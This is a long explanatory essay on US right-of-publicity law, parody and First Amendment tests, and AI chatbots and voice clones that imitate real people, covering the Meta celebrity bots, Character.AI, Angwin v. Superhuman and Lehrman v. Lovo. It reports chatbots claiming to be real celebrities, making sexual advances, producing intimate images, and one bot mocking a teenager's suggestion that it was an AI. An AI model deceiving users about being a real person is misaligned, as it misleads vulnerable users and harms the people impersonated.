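# Personality rights, parody exemptions and AI personas of real people

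## AI personas of real people and the parody label

An AI persona of a real person is a generative system set up to speak, write or appear as that person. It may be a chatbot that answers messages as a pop singer, a synthetic copy of an actor's voice, or an avatar with a footballer's face. Some celebrities license such personas, and some influencers build their own to keep up with messages from fans. Many others are made without permission, and the people who make or host them sometimes label them "parody". American law gives parody considerable protection as speech, so the label suggests that the persona is lawful, and perhaps also that nobody will take it seriously.

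The best-known case concerns Meta. In late August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) described dozens of chatbots on the company's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp platforms that used the names and likenesses (recognisable representations, by picture, voice or other identifying features) of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Ordinary users had built many of the bots with a Meta tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three celebrity bots herself, including two "parody" Taylor Swifts. Users had interacted with all her bots, including several invented characters, more than 10 million times in total, and the Swift bots' share is unknown. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said she had created the bots as part of product testing.

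Reuters journalists tested the celebrity bots over several weeks. The bots' replies often included claims to be the real actor or singer, along with sexual advances and proposals to meet. The Swift bots generated invitations to the singer's Nashville home and tour bus. When asked for intimate pictures, the bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of those celebrities in bathtubs or lingerie. Users could also publish bots of child actors. Stone conceded that Meta's tools should not have made the intimate images or any pictures of the children, and he attributed the lingerie images to poor enforcement of Meta's policies.

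He defended the characters themselves on other grounds, telling Reuters that Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" but allowed celebrity characters that the company had labelled as parody. Many of the bots, but not all, carried that label. Meta took down the employee's bots in August, shortly after the journalists began testing them, and deleted about a dozen celebrity bots just before the story came out. The later batch included both labelled and unlabelled bots, which is odd if the label made a bot acceptable. The sexual images may have been reason enough to remove them, but Stone would not comment on the removals.

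Meta's rules for users also do not seem to include the parody exception. Earlier in 2025 Futurism, drawing on an NBC investigation, summarised the policies for AI Studio, Meta's chatbot-building tool. Characters could not impersonate living people, and could evoke a real person only if that person had been dead for more than 100 years. NBC still found bots of Swift and Justin Bieber, although Meta claimed to review every bot before it went live. Neither news report shows whether Meta changed the rule between the two investigations or had always allowed parodies.

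According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, Meta's internal guidelines for its AI products permitted an article falsely reporting that a member of the British royal family had chlamydia, as long as a disclaimer said that the story was untrue. As with the Swift bots, adding a notice was enough to make otherwise forbidden content acceptable to Meta.

Meta's celebrity bots account for a small part of the traffic to AI personas of real people. On Character.AI, users create chatbots for one another. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected data from the platform between July 2024 and January 2025. They counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters based on real people, about a tenth of all the interactions they could link to a fandom. Roughly two thirds of the 2.2 billion were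 with members of K-pop bands. The true total is almost certainly higher, because they sampled at most five characters per creator and analysed only those with English greetings. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) records 25 million interactions with a single bot that casts the K-pop singer Jungkook as the user's boss, more than twice the figure for the Meta employee's whole collection.

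AI personas also imitate people who are not famous. Fortune (2025) reported on Character.AI bots that used the picture of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who had died, and imitated his personality. One had a call feature with his voice. Lawyers for his mother complained, and the company acknowledged that the bots broke its terms of service.

### How a persona is built

Creators made most of these personas by filling in a web form. Kieserman and colleagues list the fields on Character.AI as a name of up to 20 characters (the example shown to creators is "Albert Einstein"), a tagline of up to 50, a description of up to 500, an opening greeting, and a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters that sets out how the character should talk and behave. Only the name and greeting are compulsory. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), AI Studio needed only a description, which the system used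 to generate a name, a tagline and four candidate profile pictures. The user could then rewrite the instructions, preferably as firm commands, and add sample dialogue for the bot to imitate.

The platform passes this text to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to continue a text plausibly. Each time a user sends a message, the model typically receives the persona text, the conversation so far and the new message, and generates a reply. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and the persona's creator usually never sees them.

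A short form is enough to create a persona of a celebrity, because the model's training text already contains years of interviews and gossip about them. For a lesser-known person, the builder has to supply material. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026), a joint project of National Taiwan University and the company CMoney, describes personas of influencers built from their social media data. The researchers obtained explicit consent from everyone whose persona they evaluated. Instagram creators can also base an AI version of themselves on their own posts, as Meta (2024) announced when it launched AI Studio.

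Voices and faces are easy to add. A Character.AI user can create a custom voice from a clear 10-to-15-second recording, according to Digital Trends. In July 2026 Meta introduced an image generator that let people put any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by tagging the account. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), the people depicted were not notified and had to opt out if they objected.

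An experiment that Kieserman and colleagues designed for another purpose bears on whether a parody label reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one Character.AI character, wrote its age in just one of four text fields (tagline, description, greeting or definition), and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one declined to answer, so the researchers concluded that the model receives all four fields. They then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently prevailed, and as the number of contradictions grew, the bots became more likely to give an age that appeared in none of them.

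Ages are simpler than identities, so the result applies only loosely here. But a creator who types "parody" in the tagline and "you are Taylor Swift" in the definition has probably given the model conflicting instructions, and can't know which it will follow in a given reply. If the platform displays a parody badge on the profile page, outside the form, the model may never receive it. In either case, a bot labeled as parody could still claim to be the real singer.

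Several parties therefore shape what a persona says. On Character.AI, the creator chooses the person and writes the instructions, while the company provides the form, the running model and the audience. Each message from the person chatting also steers the next reply. Some creators add a disclaimer to the greeting to signal that they do not fully control what the character says. Kieserman and colleagues found that Reddit users disagreed about whom to blame for an unwelcome reply, with some blaming the platform, some the creator and some the person chatting. Meta held more of these roles itself. It ran AI Studio, reviewed the bots before publication and had developed Llama 3.1, the underlying language model. In the employee's Swift bots, everything except the identity came from Meta, because a member of its own staff had also filled in the form.

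A dedicated character is becoming unnecessary for creating an AI persona of a real person. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). In August it stopped people from creating or editing characters in AI Studio, though it kept existing ones active and began moving them to newer models. Three months later, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) described how an adult performer, Vanniall, posed as a fan and asked Muse, Meta's general assistant, to play her in an ordinary chat. Muse based its portrayal on public information, including a recent interview in which she had criticised Meta's double standard on sexual content, and confirmed that it would stay in character until the user ended the role-play. It refused to play her as someone who never says no, but it would produce a "fictional" version that Cole found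 indistinguishable from the real woman.

The user had to supply only a name and a scenario. This kind of persona has no profile page where a platform could display a label. The word "fictional" served much the same purpose in that chat as "parody" had on the Swift bots.

### Parody, satire and three different notices

Parody imitates a person or work to comment on or mock that same person or work. Satire uses the imitation to mock something else. A Taylor Swift bot that turned every question into a song about an ex-boyfriend would be a parody of Swift. If it used her voice to ridicule the price of concert tickets, it would be satire.

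The "parody" bots in the Meta case do not fit either description easily. In the exchange Reuters published, the bot suggested that it and the tester "write a love story", which echoes the title of a Swift song. The rest is flirtation that does not obviously mock anything about Swift. Reuters printed only a few lines, so there may have been clearer parody elsewhere. But a platform can label a bot "parody" without anyone checking whether its conversations contain any.

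People also confuse the parody label with two other notices, one about whether the content is AI-generated and one about whether the person shown agreed to it. A publisher who uses a parody label is claiming that the content mocks that person. The label doesn't establish that AI was involved, since people have long run parody accounts by hand. It also doesn't establish whether the person agreed, because celebrities sometimes take part in jokes at their own expense. Most readers will assume that the person had nothing to do with it, but the label doesn't state this.

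An AI disclosure is a notice that the speaker is a machine or that the content is machine-made, such as Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label. According to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026), Instagram replaced its "AI creator" label with this one and will limit recommendations for synthetic influencers that do not disclose that they are AI. Such a notice does not show whose face is being used or whether that person consented, so the same notice could be accurate on both an influencer's authorised double and a stranger's unauthorised copy.

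In a non-affiliation disclaimer, the publisher states that the person depicted did not authorise or endorse the persona. Of the notices, this one comes closest to addressing what that person is likely to care about, which is consent. It is also the most awkward for the publisher, because it puts the lack of permission in writing. Readers cannot tell from it whether the persona is a parody or AI-generated.

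Meta's earlier celebrity characters show that a person can lend their face to an AI persona without endorsing what it says. In 2023 the company gave the faces of well-known people to characters with other names, and a representative told Fortune (2023) that the public figures should be seen as actors playing AIs. Tom Brady's character, "Bru", did not appear to recognise Brady's own line of snacks. A non-affiliation disclaimer would have been false because Brady was involved, but users would have been wrong to take Bru's opinions for his.

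A bot can contradict whatever notice the platform displays, leaving the user to decide which to believe. Adult researchers for the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action tested Character.AI bots through accounts registered to children. In one chat, a researcher posing as a 15-year-old boy said his mother had warned him that the Patrick Mahomes he was chatting with, a version of the American football player, was really an AI. The bot ridiculed the idea and suggested that she was watching too much CNN.

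The Meta case leaves open whether the label "parody" excuses the use of someone's identity and whether it protects users. California's right of publicity restricts commercial use of a person's name or likeness. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that he doubted the celebrity bots would qualify for its exceptions, because they simply used the stars' images and did not create something entirely new. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA was worried about obsessive fans who form attachments to a bot that looks and talks like a star. Reuters had reported the same month that a cognitively impaired man died on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. A court could find that a persona is lawful parody even if it fools some users, or that it infringes the rights of the person it imitates even if it fools nobody.

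## What the right of publicity protects

The right of publicity began as a branch of privacy law, and in some states it still is one. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled four to three against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait had appeared on some 25,000 flour advertisements without her permission. The court held that the law recognised no right to privacy. Newspapers took her side, and the legislature responded the next year by codifying a right of privacy in what became sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, as Rosenthal and Werbin recount. New Yorkers still sue under those sections when a company uses their identity.

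Unlike Roberson, who wanted to be left alone, baseball players wanted to be paid for their pictures. Privacy law was a poor basis for that because a privacy claim belonged to one person and could not be sold. The federal appeals court in New York addressed this problem in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a dispute between two companies that sold gum with players' photographs. Haelan had exclusive contracts with the players, and Topps had persuaded some of them to sign with it as well. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, which gave Haelan nothing to enforce against a rival. The court disagreed, holding that a person also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant somebody the exclusive use of it. Judge Jerome Frank called this a "right of publicity".

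The court in *Haelan* first named the right of publicity while interpreting New York law, but New York's highest court held in *Stephano v. News Group Publications* (1984) that the state has no separate common-law right of publicity, only the privacy statute. Other states adopted the right, some by statute and some by court decision.

The Supreme Court has considered the right once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini was a "human cannonball" whose act at an Ohio fair lasted about 15 seconds. A television station filmed all of it against his wishes and showed it on the evening news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not prevent Ohio from making the station pay him. The majority compared the right to patents and copyrights, which reward people for work the public enjoys, and reasoned that fewer people would buy tickets to an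 act they had already seen at home. *Zacchini* is an imperfect precedent for AI personas because the station broadcast his actual performance, whereas a persona generates words the person never spoke.

### Elements and remedies

A plaintiff must nearly always show that someone used their identity for commercial advantage without consent. California also requires proof of injury. The details vary enough to change the outcome of a case, as they do between New York's statute and California's two overlapping claims.

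| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice of a living person | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity in any recognisable form |
| Use | Within New York, for advertising or trade | On or in products or goods, or to advertise or sell goods or services | To the defendant's advantage, commercial or otherwise |
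| Consent | Must be written | Must be given beforehand | Need not be written |
| Knowledge | Needed only for exemplary damages | Needed for liability | Not needed |
| Injury | Determines the damages | Required | Required |
| Remedies | Injunction, damages for injuries, exemplary damages | The greater of $750 or actual damages, plus profits; punitive damages; legal fees for the winner | Injunction, actual damages, punitive damages in bad cases |

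Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), a ruling on cloned voices, lists the New York elements. The journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against the owner of the writing assistant Grammarly, lists the common-law elements in California. California courts also require a direct connection between the use and the commercial purpose before they apply section 3344.

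New York sets no minimum award and gives a plaintiff one year to sue. Under section 51, printed in the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages*, a jury may add exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, if the use was knowing. Section 50 also makes the use a misdemeanor, according to the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*.

Courts have kept California's $750 minimum award small, even when a company uses a name thousands of times. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), an authenticator of collectibles found his name on 14,060 certificates that he had not approved and asked for $750 for each, about $10.5 million. The court awarded $750 in total. By that reasoning, a celebrity is entitled to the same minimum whether a chatbot imitating them sends one message or ten million. The plaintiff can also claim the defendant's profits, which are worth more. The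 plaintiff has to prove only the gross revenue from the use, and the defendant must then prove its expenses. Either side may have to pay the other's legal fees if it loses.

Neither New York nor California law requires plaintiffs to be famous. In *Beverley v. Women's Med. Ctr* (1991), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a doctor recovered damages from a clinic that had put her photograph in a promotional calendar. California judges agree less about the value of an unknown person's identity. Spokeo, a website that compiles information about individuals, advertised its subscriptions with partly redacted profiles of ordinary people. In *Kellman et al v. Spokeo, Inc* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let those people's claims proceed, but acknowledged that other district courts had ruled both ways on many of the same issues.

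### How identity came to include more than a name or picture

Imitation raised a harder problem than photographs did. In the 1980s an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's recording as closely as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

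In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected Midler's claim under section 3344, reasoning that the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's and that "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. She won under the common law instead. The court limited its holding to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

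Tom Waits brought a similar case against Frito-Lay, which had hired a Waits impersonator for a Doritos radio advertisement. Waits refused on principle to do commercials, and some listeners would have concluded that he had changed his mind. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the same appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. The jury had divided the compensation into $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and professional standing, and $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings.

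A company can violate a celebrity's right of publicity without imitating their voice. A Michigan company rented out "Here's Johnny" portable toilets, using the phrase that had introduced Johnny Carson on television every night, and advertised them as "The World's Foremost Commodian". In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that customers were unlikely to think Carson was behind the business, so his unfair-competition claim failed. But it held that the company had violated his right of publicity by appropriating his identity. It added that the company could have used his actual name, such as "J. William Carson", without violating the right if the name did not identify him as the celebrity.

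*White v. Samsung* (1992) extended the right furthest. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game board, and readers recognised Vanna White of the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under section 3344, but it allowed her common-law claim and rejected Samsung's parody defence. Judge Alex Kozinski objected in a dissent that the ruling made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind people of a celebrity. His concern is serious because almost any joke about a famous person has to remind the audience of that person. Changing an AI persona's name may therefore not protect its maker. If users recognise a bot called "Pop Princess" as Swift from its songs and catchphrases, she can argue in a California lawsuit that the maker has used her identity.

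### Differences between states

Midler would have a weaker claim in a state whose law covers only names and pictures. The Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York* records that New York added voice in 1995. Massachusetts long listed only name, portrait and picture. Some states have recently changed their lists through new digital-replica statutes. According to Angwin's *New York Times* essay, quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), some states limit the right to advertising and others limit it to celebrities. She wants a federal law to replace the differing state laws.

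States also differ on how long the right lasts after death. California protects an identity for 70 years, New York for 40 and Indiana for 100. In Tennessee the right can last indefinitely if the heirs keep exploiting it. New York's section 50-f covers only people who lived in the state when they died and whose identity had commercial value. Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* shows that this value may arise "because of" the death. That wording might cover someone like Sewell Setzer III, the teenager whom Character.AI users imitated after his death made the news, if he had lived in New York. It offers nothing to most people who die in obscurity. Heirs who qualify can claim at least $2,000, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus the profits from the unauthorized use.

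Nevada requires written consent for commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness, but makes an unusual exception for impersonating the person in a live performance, presumably because celebrity impersonation is a business in Las Vegas. An Elvis impersonator on a casino stage can rely on that exception. A court would have to stretch the word "performance" to cover a chatbot, which responds live in a sense but is software that answers thousands of people at once.

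### Why the law protects identity at all

Lawyers have offered several justifications for the right, and the choice among them matters most for a persona that deceives nobody. An example is a Taylor Swift chatbot whose users all know that it is software and that she was not involved.

One argument for the right is that people who put time, skill and money into becoming famous should collect the rewards. Melville Nimmer, a lawyer for Paramount, made this argument in 1954 in the first major article on the right, and *Zacchini* relies partly on the same idea. If it is correct, it doesn't matter whether the bot is honest, because its appeal still comes from Swift's years of work. One weakness is that audiences and the media also help to create a celebrity's image, as the legal scholar Michael Madow argued in 1993, which makes it less obvious that the celebrity should own all of its value. The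 argument also doesn't explain why Roberson, who had done nothing to become known, deserved protection from the flour company.

Another argument is purely economic. California's supreme court, in a passage that Angwin quotes, observed that the public's reaction to a name "may be fortuitous" and still make the name valuable. According to this argument, someone has to control that value or overuse will exhaust it. The honest Swift bot would then infringe if it took business from a persona that Swift could have licensed, and such a market exists, since some celebrities license AI versions of themselves. But the reasoning is partly circular. Companies pay for permission largely because the law requires it, and the price they pay is then used as evidence that an unlicensed user has taken something.

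Waits had decided what his voice would not be used for, and the jury compensated him for Frito-Lay's overriding that decision rather than for lost sales. New York courts take a similar view of their statute, which they read as protecting "a person's identity, not merely a property interest", in a passage Oetken quotes. Dignity and autonomy provide the strongest argument against an honest persona. A singer may be humiliated by a bot that offers sex to strangers in her name, even when every stranger knows it is a bot. The same argument poses the greatest danger to parody, since mockery is supposed to injure its target's dignity. There is also no obvious reason to limit the argument to commercial uses, although both states' statutes are largely limited to them.

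If the right of publicity existed only to prevent deception, a bot that disclosed it was not the real person would be lawful. Federal trademark law already covers deception through false endorsement claims, which require the plaintiff to show that people are likely to be misled about sponsorship or approval. Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets shows that the right of publicity is different, because Johnny Carson won on that claim even though he lost on confusion.

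Confusion can still matter in practice. When the trading app Robinhood used the rapper Ice Cube's image and a version of his catchphrase in a newsletter, a federal court dismissed his suit because he had not explained how anyone would think he endorsed the company. *Can a Brand Use Ice Cube's Signature Catchphrase in a Newsletter*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, points out that confusion is not an element of his California publicity claims. The judge treated its absence as a failure to show injury, which a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear the case. The firm is right about California law, but a defendant with a clear disclaimer could also argue in federal court that the plaintiff was not injured.

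### Angwin v. Superhuman: a name without a face or voice

Grammarly's "Expert Review" put real people's names on machine-written advice. Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, launched the feature in August 2025 for paying customers, whose subscriptions cost $12 a month according to Julia Angwin's complaint. A customer who submitted writing saw the message "finding experts to review your piece", then a line like "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short account of her career. Comments such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared beside the text under her name. Clicking a comment showed a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her, and a button to insert an example into the draft.

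Angwin had not agreed to any of this. She learned of the feature from an article that the journalist Casey Newton published on 9 March 2026 after finding himself among the experts. Two days later she sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, a proposed class that includes hundreds of others. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* lists Stephen King and Steven Pinker among the experts, along with little-known academics and people who had died.

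**Identity.** Angwin can rely on her name, which both statutes have covered from the start, so the absence of a face or voice hardly matters. If Grammarly had analysed her articles but attributed the same advice to "an investigative journalist", a claim over the imitation of her writing style would probably fail in New York, where courts have consistently dismissed claims over fictitious names, even when the character shared traits with a real person. In California she could argue that readers recognised her anyway, as viewers recognised White in the robot.

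**Use and commercial advantage.** Superhuman has an office in New York City, and Angwin alleges that thousands of New Yorkers used the tool, which would satisfy the requirement of use within the state. New York courts define trade purposes as use that would "draw trade to the firm". The feature was part of a paid plan, and Superhuman presumably hoped that displaying King's name to subscribers would do that. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) identifies the central issue as what happens when a person's identity becomes part of the product being sold. California's Section 3344 forbids using a name "on or in" products and goods, but mentions services only in connection with advertising and selling. Angwin therefore pleads that Superhuman used the names to sell both access to the tool and products linked to it.

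Superhuman may have a defence in section 51 itself, which allows the use of an author's name in connection with literary works that the author has sold under that name. A bookshop, for example, can advertise King's novels without his written consent. Superhuman could argue that it was crediting writers for ideas in their published work, and the word "inspired" would support that argument. Angwin would answer that advice such as "Sharpen the opening" was never her work. She complains that Grammarly guessed what advice she would give, and that she might disagree with that advice. If she is right about how the tool worked, the exception seems unlikely to apply.

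**Consent and knowledge.** The complaint alleges that Superhuman neither asked the experts nor told them. Lack of consent is the simplest element for Angwin to prove, particularly in New York, where consent must be written. To win under section 3344, or to obtain exemplary damages in New York, she must also show that Superhuman knowingly used her name. This is less simple because, if software selected the names, Superhuman might say that no employee knew hers was among them. That excuse would be difficult to maintain for a feature designed to display experts' names, and even harder after Newton's article.

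Angwin claims she was harmed because she lost control over the commercial use of her name, wasn't paid for it, and risked blame from users who got bad grades or poor evaluations because of advice she never gave. She does not identify any user who blamed her. The lost fee is probably the easiest loss to prove, although it may be modest for one name among hundreds. A class of 500 people would be guaranteed at least $375,000 at California's minimum rate, which is small for a company that Angwin says earns $700 million a year.

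She may not be able to use California law. Federal courts in New York have generally applied the law of the plaintiff's home state to publicity claims, and she lives in New York. She replies that Superhuman built the tool at its San Francisco headquarters and distributed it from there. Her separate claim for unjust enrichment, which seeks the company's profits, may also fail, because Oetken dismissed the same kind of claim in the voice-clone case on the ground that New York's privacy statute displaces it. The New York part of her case is therefore the most secure, but the statute covers only living people and guarantees them no minimum sum.

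Superhuman withdrew Expert Review and conceded that it "fell short", as The A.V. Club's *Grammarly ditches "Expert Review" after expert rebellion and class action suit* reported, but did not admit breaking the law. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told *The Atlantic* that the legal claims were "without merit", in a statement reproduced in *A writer is suing Grammarly*. His statement leaves the company's detailed defence unclear. Withdrawing the feature reduces the need for an injunction but does not cancel damages for the months when it was running.

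No court appears to have ruled on the claims. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl, and in June 2026 Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no coverage later than the filing. Jennifer Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, nevertheless sees the suit as a sign that people calling for new legislation underestimate existing law. She has a point about named personas, because Angwin needed neither a statute about AI nor a claim that Grammarly had copied her articles. The lawyer Nicholas Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright concerns the copying of creative work, while the right of publicity concerns the use of someone's identity. The existing right may not be enough for people in states with narrower laws, so Angwin's complaint about the patchwork of state laws seems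 justified.

### Lehrman v. Lovo: cloned voices under invented names

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage have obtained the ruling that Angwin is still waiting for, though only at an early stage of their case. Lovo sold a text-to-speech subscription service. According to their complaint, people working for the company hired them anonymously through the freelance marketplace Fiverr, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. They assured Lehrman that his recordings were for "research purposes only", and Sage that hers were internal test scripts. The actors later heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast. Lovo had been selling clones of their voices as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

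In July 2025 Oetken allowed their claims under sections 50 and 51 to proceed. Because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case before trial, he had to assume that the actors' account was true. Lovo mainly argued that a 2021 New York law covering digital replicas of dead performers implied that the older sections did not cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait", in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan over a video-game character. The legislature therefore had no need to add living people to the 2021 law. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait", and thought it was probably broader, since it does not refer to any particular medium.

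The decision departs from *Midler* in a way that helps people whose voices a machine has copied. For the California statute, the appeals court in *Midler* had asked whose vocal cords produced the sound, and they were the backing singer's. That test does not suit a clone, whose sound does not come from vocal cords. Oetken asked whether listeners could recognise the actors, and found ample allegations that they could, including Lovo's own claim that its copies were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices. The invented names did not change his conclusion, because he distinguished fictional characters who share some traits with a real person from a voice that Lovo had allegedly copied whole.

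Oetken was equally flexible about the deadline for suing. New York's one-year limit normally runs from the first publication, and Lovo had publicised the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But a new publication starts a new one-year period, and Oetken found it plausible that a system keeps republishing a voice as it produces new recordings. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that keeps writing new replies as a real person. He warned that Lovo's customers could also be liable under sections 50 and 51, even though the company had promised them full commercial rights.

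The actors' federal claims went less well. Copyright law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, so the clones' output did not infringe the copyright in the actors' recordings. Oetken accepted that a voice could in principle support a false-endorsement claim, and that the plaintiff need not be a celebrity. He dismissed that claim because the voices were the product the actors sold, and the actors had not shown that their voices identified the source of a product, as a trademark does. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity), Rebecca Tushnet (2025) calls the opinion a useful map but does not endorse every detail.

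The actors' case had not reached trial when Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, according to the company's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). They had filed a revised complaint at the end of July 2025, and the parties were still arguing over whether training the software had infringed copyright. Oetken halted the case the day after the bankruptcy filing. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of its assets as $245,224. Even if Lehrman and Sage eventually win, that is about two thirds of what a jury awarded Waits in compensation alone, and other voice actors could still join the suit.

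## How courts decide whether an imitation is protected parody

A defendant who has plainly used someone's identity can still win a publicity case by relying on the First Amendment, which forbids American governments to abridge the freedom of speech. A court order against a cartoonist restricts speech just as a statute would, so courts accept that the amendment limits the right of publicity, but they disagree about how far. Post and Rothman's *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020) surveys five tests and describes courts as "flailing about in a sea of inconsistent, vague, and unhelpful" doctrine. None of the tests was designed for parody alone. A parodist has to satisfy whichever one the court uses, and calling the work a parody helps more under some than under others.

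### Why free speech limits the right

Mosk (2001), in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.*, explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court why celebrities cannot fully control the use of their images. People debate culture and values by talking about celebrities, and many use a celebrity's image to express something about themselves. A right to block all such uses would let celebrities suppress irreverent versions of themselves. It would also let them avoid the limits of defamation law, which requires a public figure to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A celebrity who could sue over the use of her face instead could suppress criticism that libel law permits.

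The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and it protects even honest advertising less than art and argument. That makes cases about soundalike advertisements, such as *Midler* and *Waits*, comparatively easy to decide. But commercial speech here means roughly speech that proposes a sale. A novel does not become commercial speech because a bookshop charges for it, and Mosk held that drawings printed on T-shirts deserve protection as well.

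*Zacchini* concerned the broadcast of an entire act, so it does not settle which imitations are protected. According to Post and Rothman, some judges still cited it as if it denied a free-speech defence to anyone who used a name or likeness commercially. Others confined it to its facts and had to devise their own tests.

### Parody, satire and the need for a target

Two Supreme Court decisions from other areas of law shape most arguments about parody. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock Campari advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell recalled losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader could have taken the interview as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that a public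 figure cannot recover damages for the distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or made with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court noted that cartoonists often intend to hurt their subjects, and it doubted that any principled rule could separate outrageous cartoons from acceptable ones.

*Hustler* therefore protects mockery that nobody believes. It helps defendants less against publicity claims, because the case did not involve one. Under *Carson*, a publicity claim can succeed even if nobody was confused, so showing that the audience recognized the joke is not enough to defeat it.

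The other decision concerns copyright. The rap group 2 Live Crew released a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody can be fair use, copyright law's defence for purposes such as criticism and comment. Justice David Souter reasoned that a parodist has to imitate the original to make a point about it. Satire, he wrote, "can stand on its own two feet", so a satirist needs another justification for borrowing. The Court thought listeners could hear the group's crude lyrics as a comment on the naivety of Orbison's song, and it sent the case back for more evidence about the parody's effect on the market.

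Penguin Books lost a case over that distinction three years later. *The Cat NOT in the Hat!* retold the O.J. Simpson murder trial in the style of Dr. Seuss, with the words "A Parody" on the cover. A federal appeals court found that the book mocked the trial but not Dr. Seuss, and it upheld an order blocking publication. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in 2023, when it ruled against Andy Warhol's foundation over a magazine's use of his silkscreen of the musician Prince. The silkscreen did not comment on the photograph Warhol had based it on.

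The equivalent argument for imitations of people is that a comedian must evoke Taylor Swift to mock her but can complain about ticket prices without imitating her voice. Courts hearing publicity cases have not consistently adopted this argument. In some cases, defendants have lost because they were not mocking the person they imitated, but in others this made no difference.

In *White*, Samsung's parody defence failed even though its advertisement had a target. The advertisement with the robot in the wig belonged to a series that showed Samsung products still working in the next century, and its caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung argued that it was parodying Vanna White and her programme. The court's majority described the difference between a parody and a knock-off as the difference between "fun" and "profit". It accepted that the advertisement contained a spoof,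 but considered the spoof subservient to the real message, which was to buy Samsung video recorders.

That remark cannot be right as it stands, since *Hustler* charged for its magazine and 2 Live Crew sold many records. The majority's narrower point, that Samsung used the joke to sell something else, is sounder. Judge Alex Kozinski objected to that point too when the full court declined to rehear the case in 1993. He wrote that advertising receives less protection than other speech but still receives some, which the majority had not weighed. He also pointed out that copyright owners must tolerate fair use and see their rights expire, while his colleagues had given White a right broader than any copyright, with no exception for parody. In 2001, California's highest court partly supplied the missing exception.

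### The transformative use test

Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio whose members had died, and the company that owned their rights sued him. In *Comedy III*, the California Supreme Court accepted that the drawing was expressive and that Saderup was not advertising anything, but it still ruled against him. He had to pay the company the $75,000 that both sides agreed he had made from the sales, plus $150,000 in legal fees.

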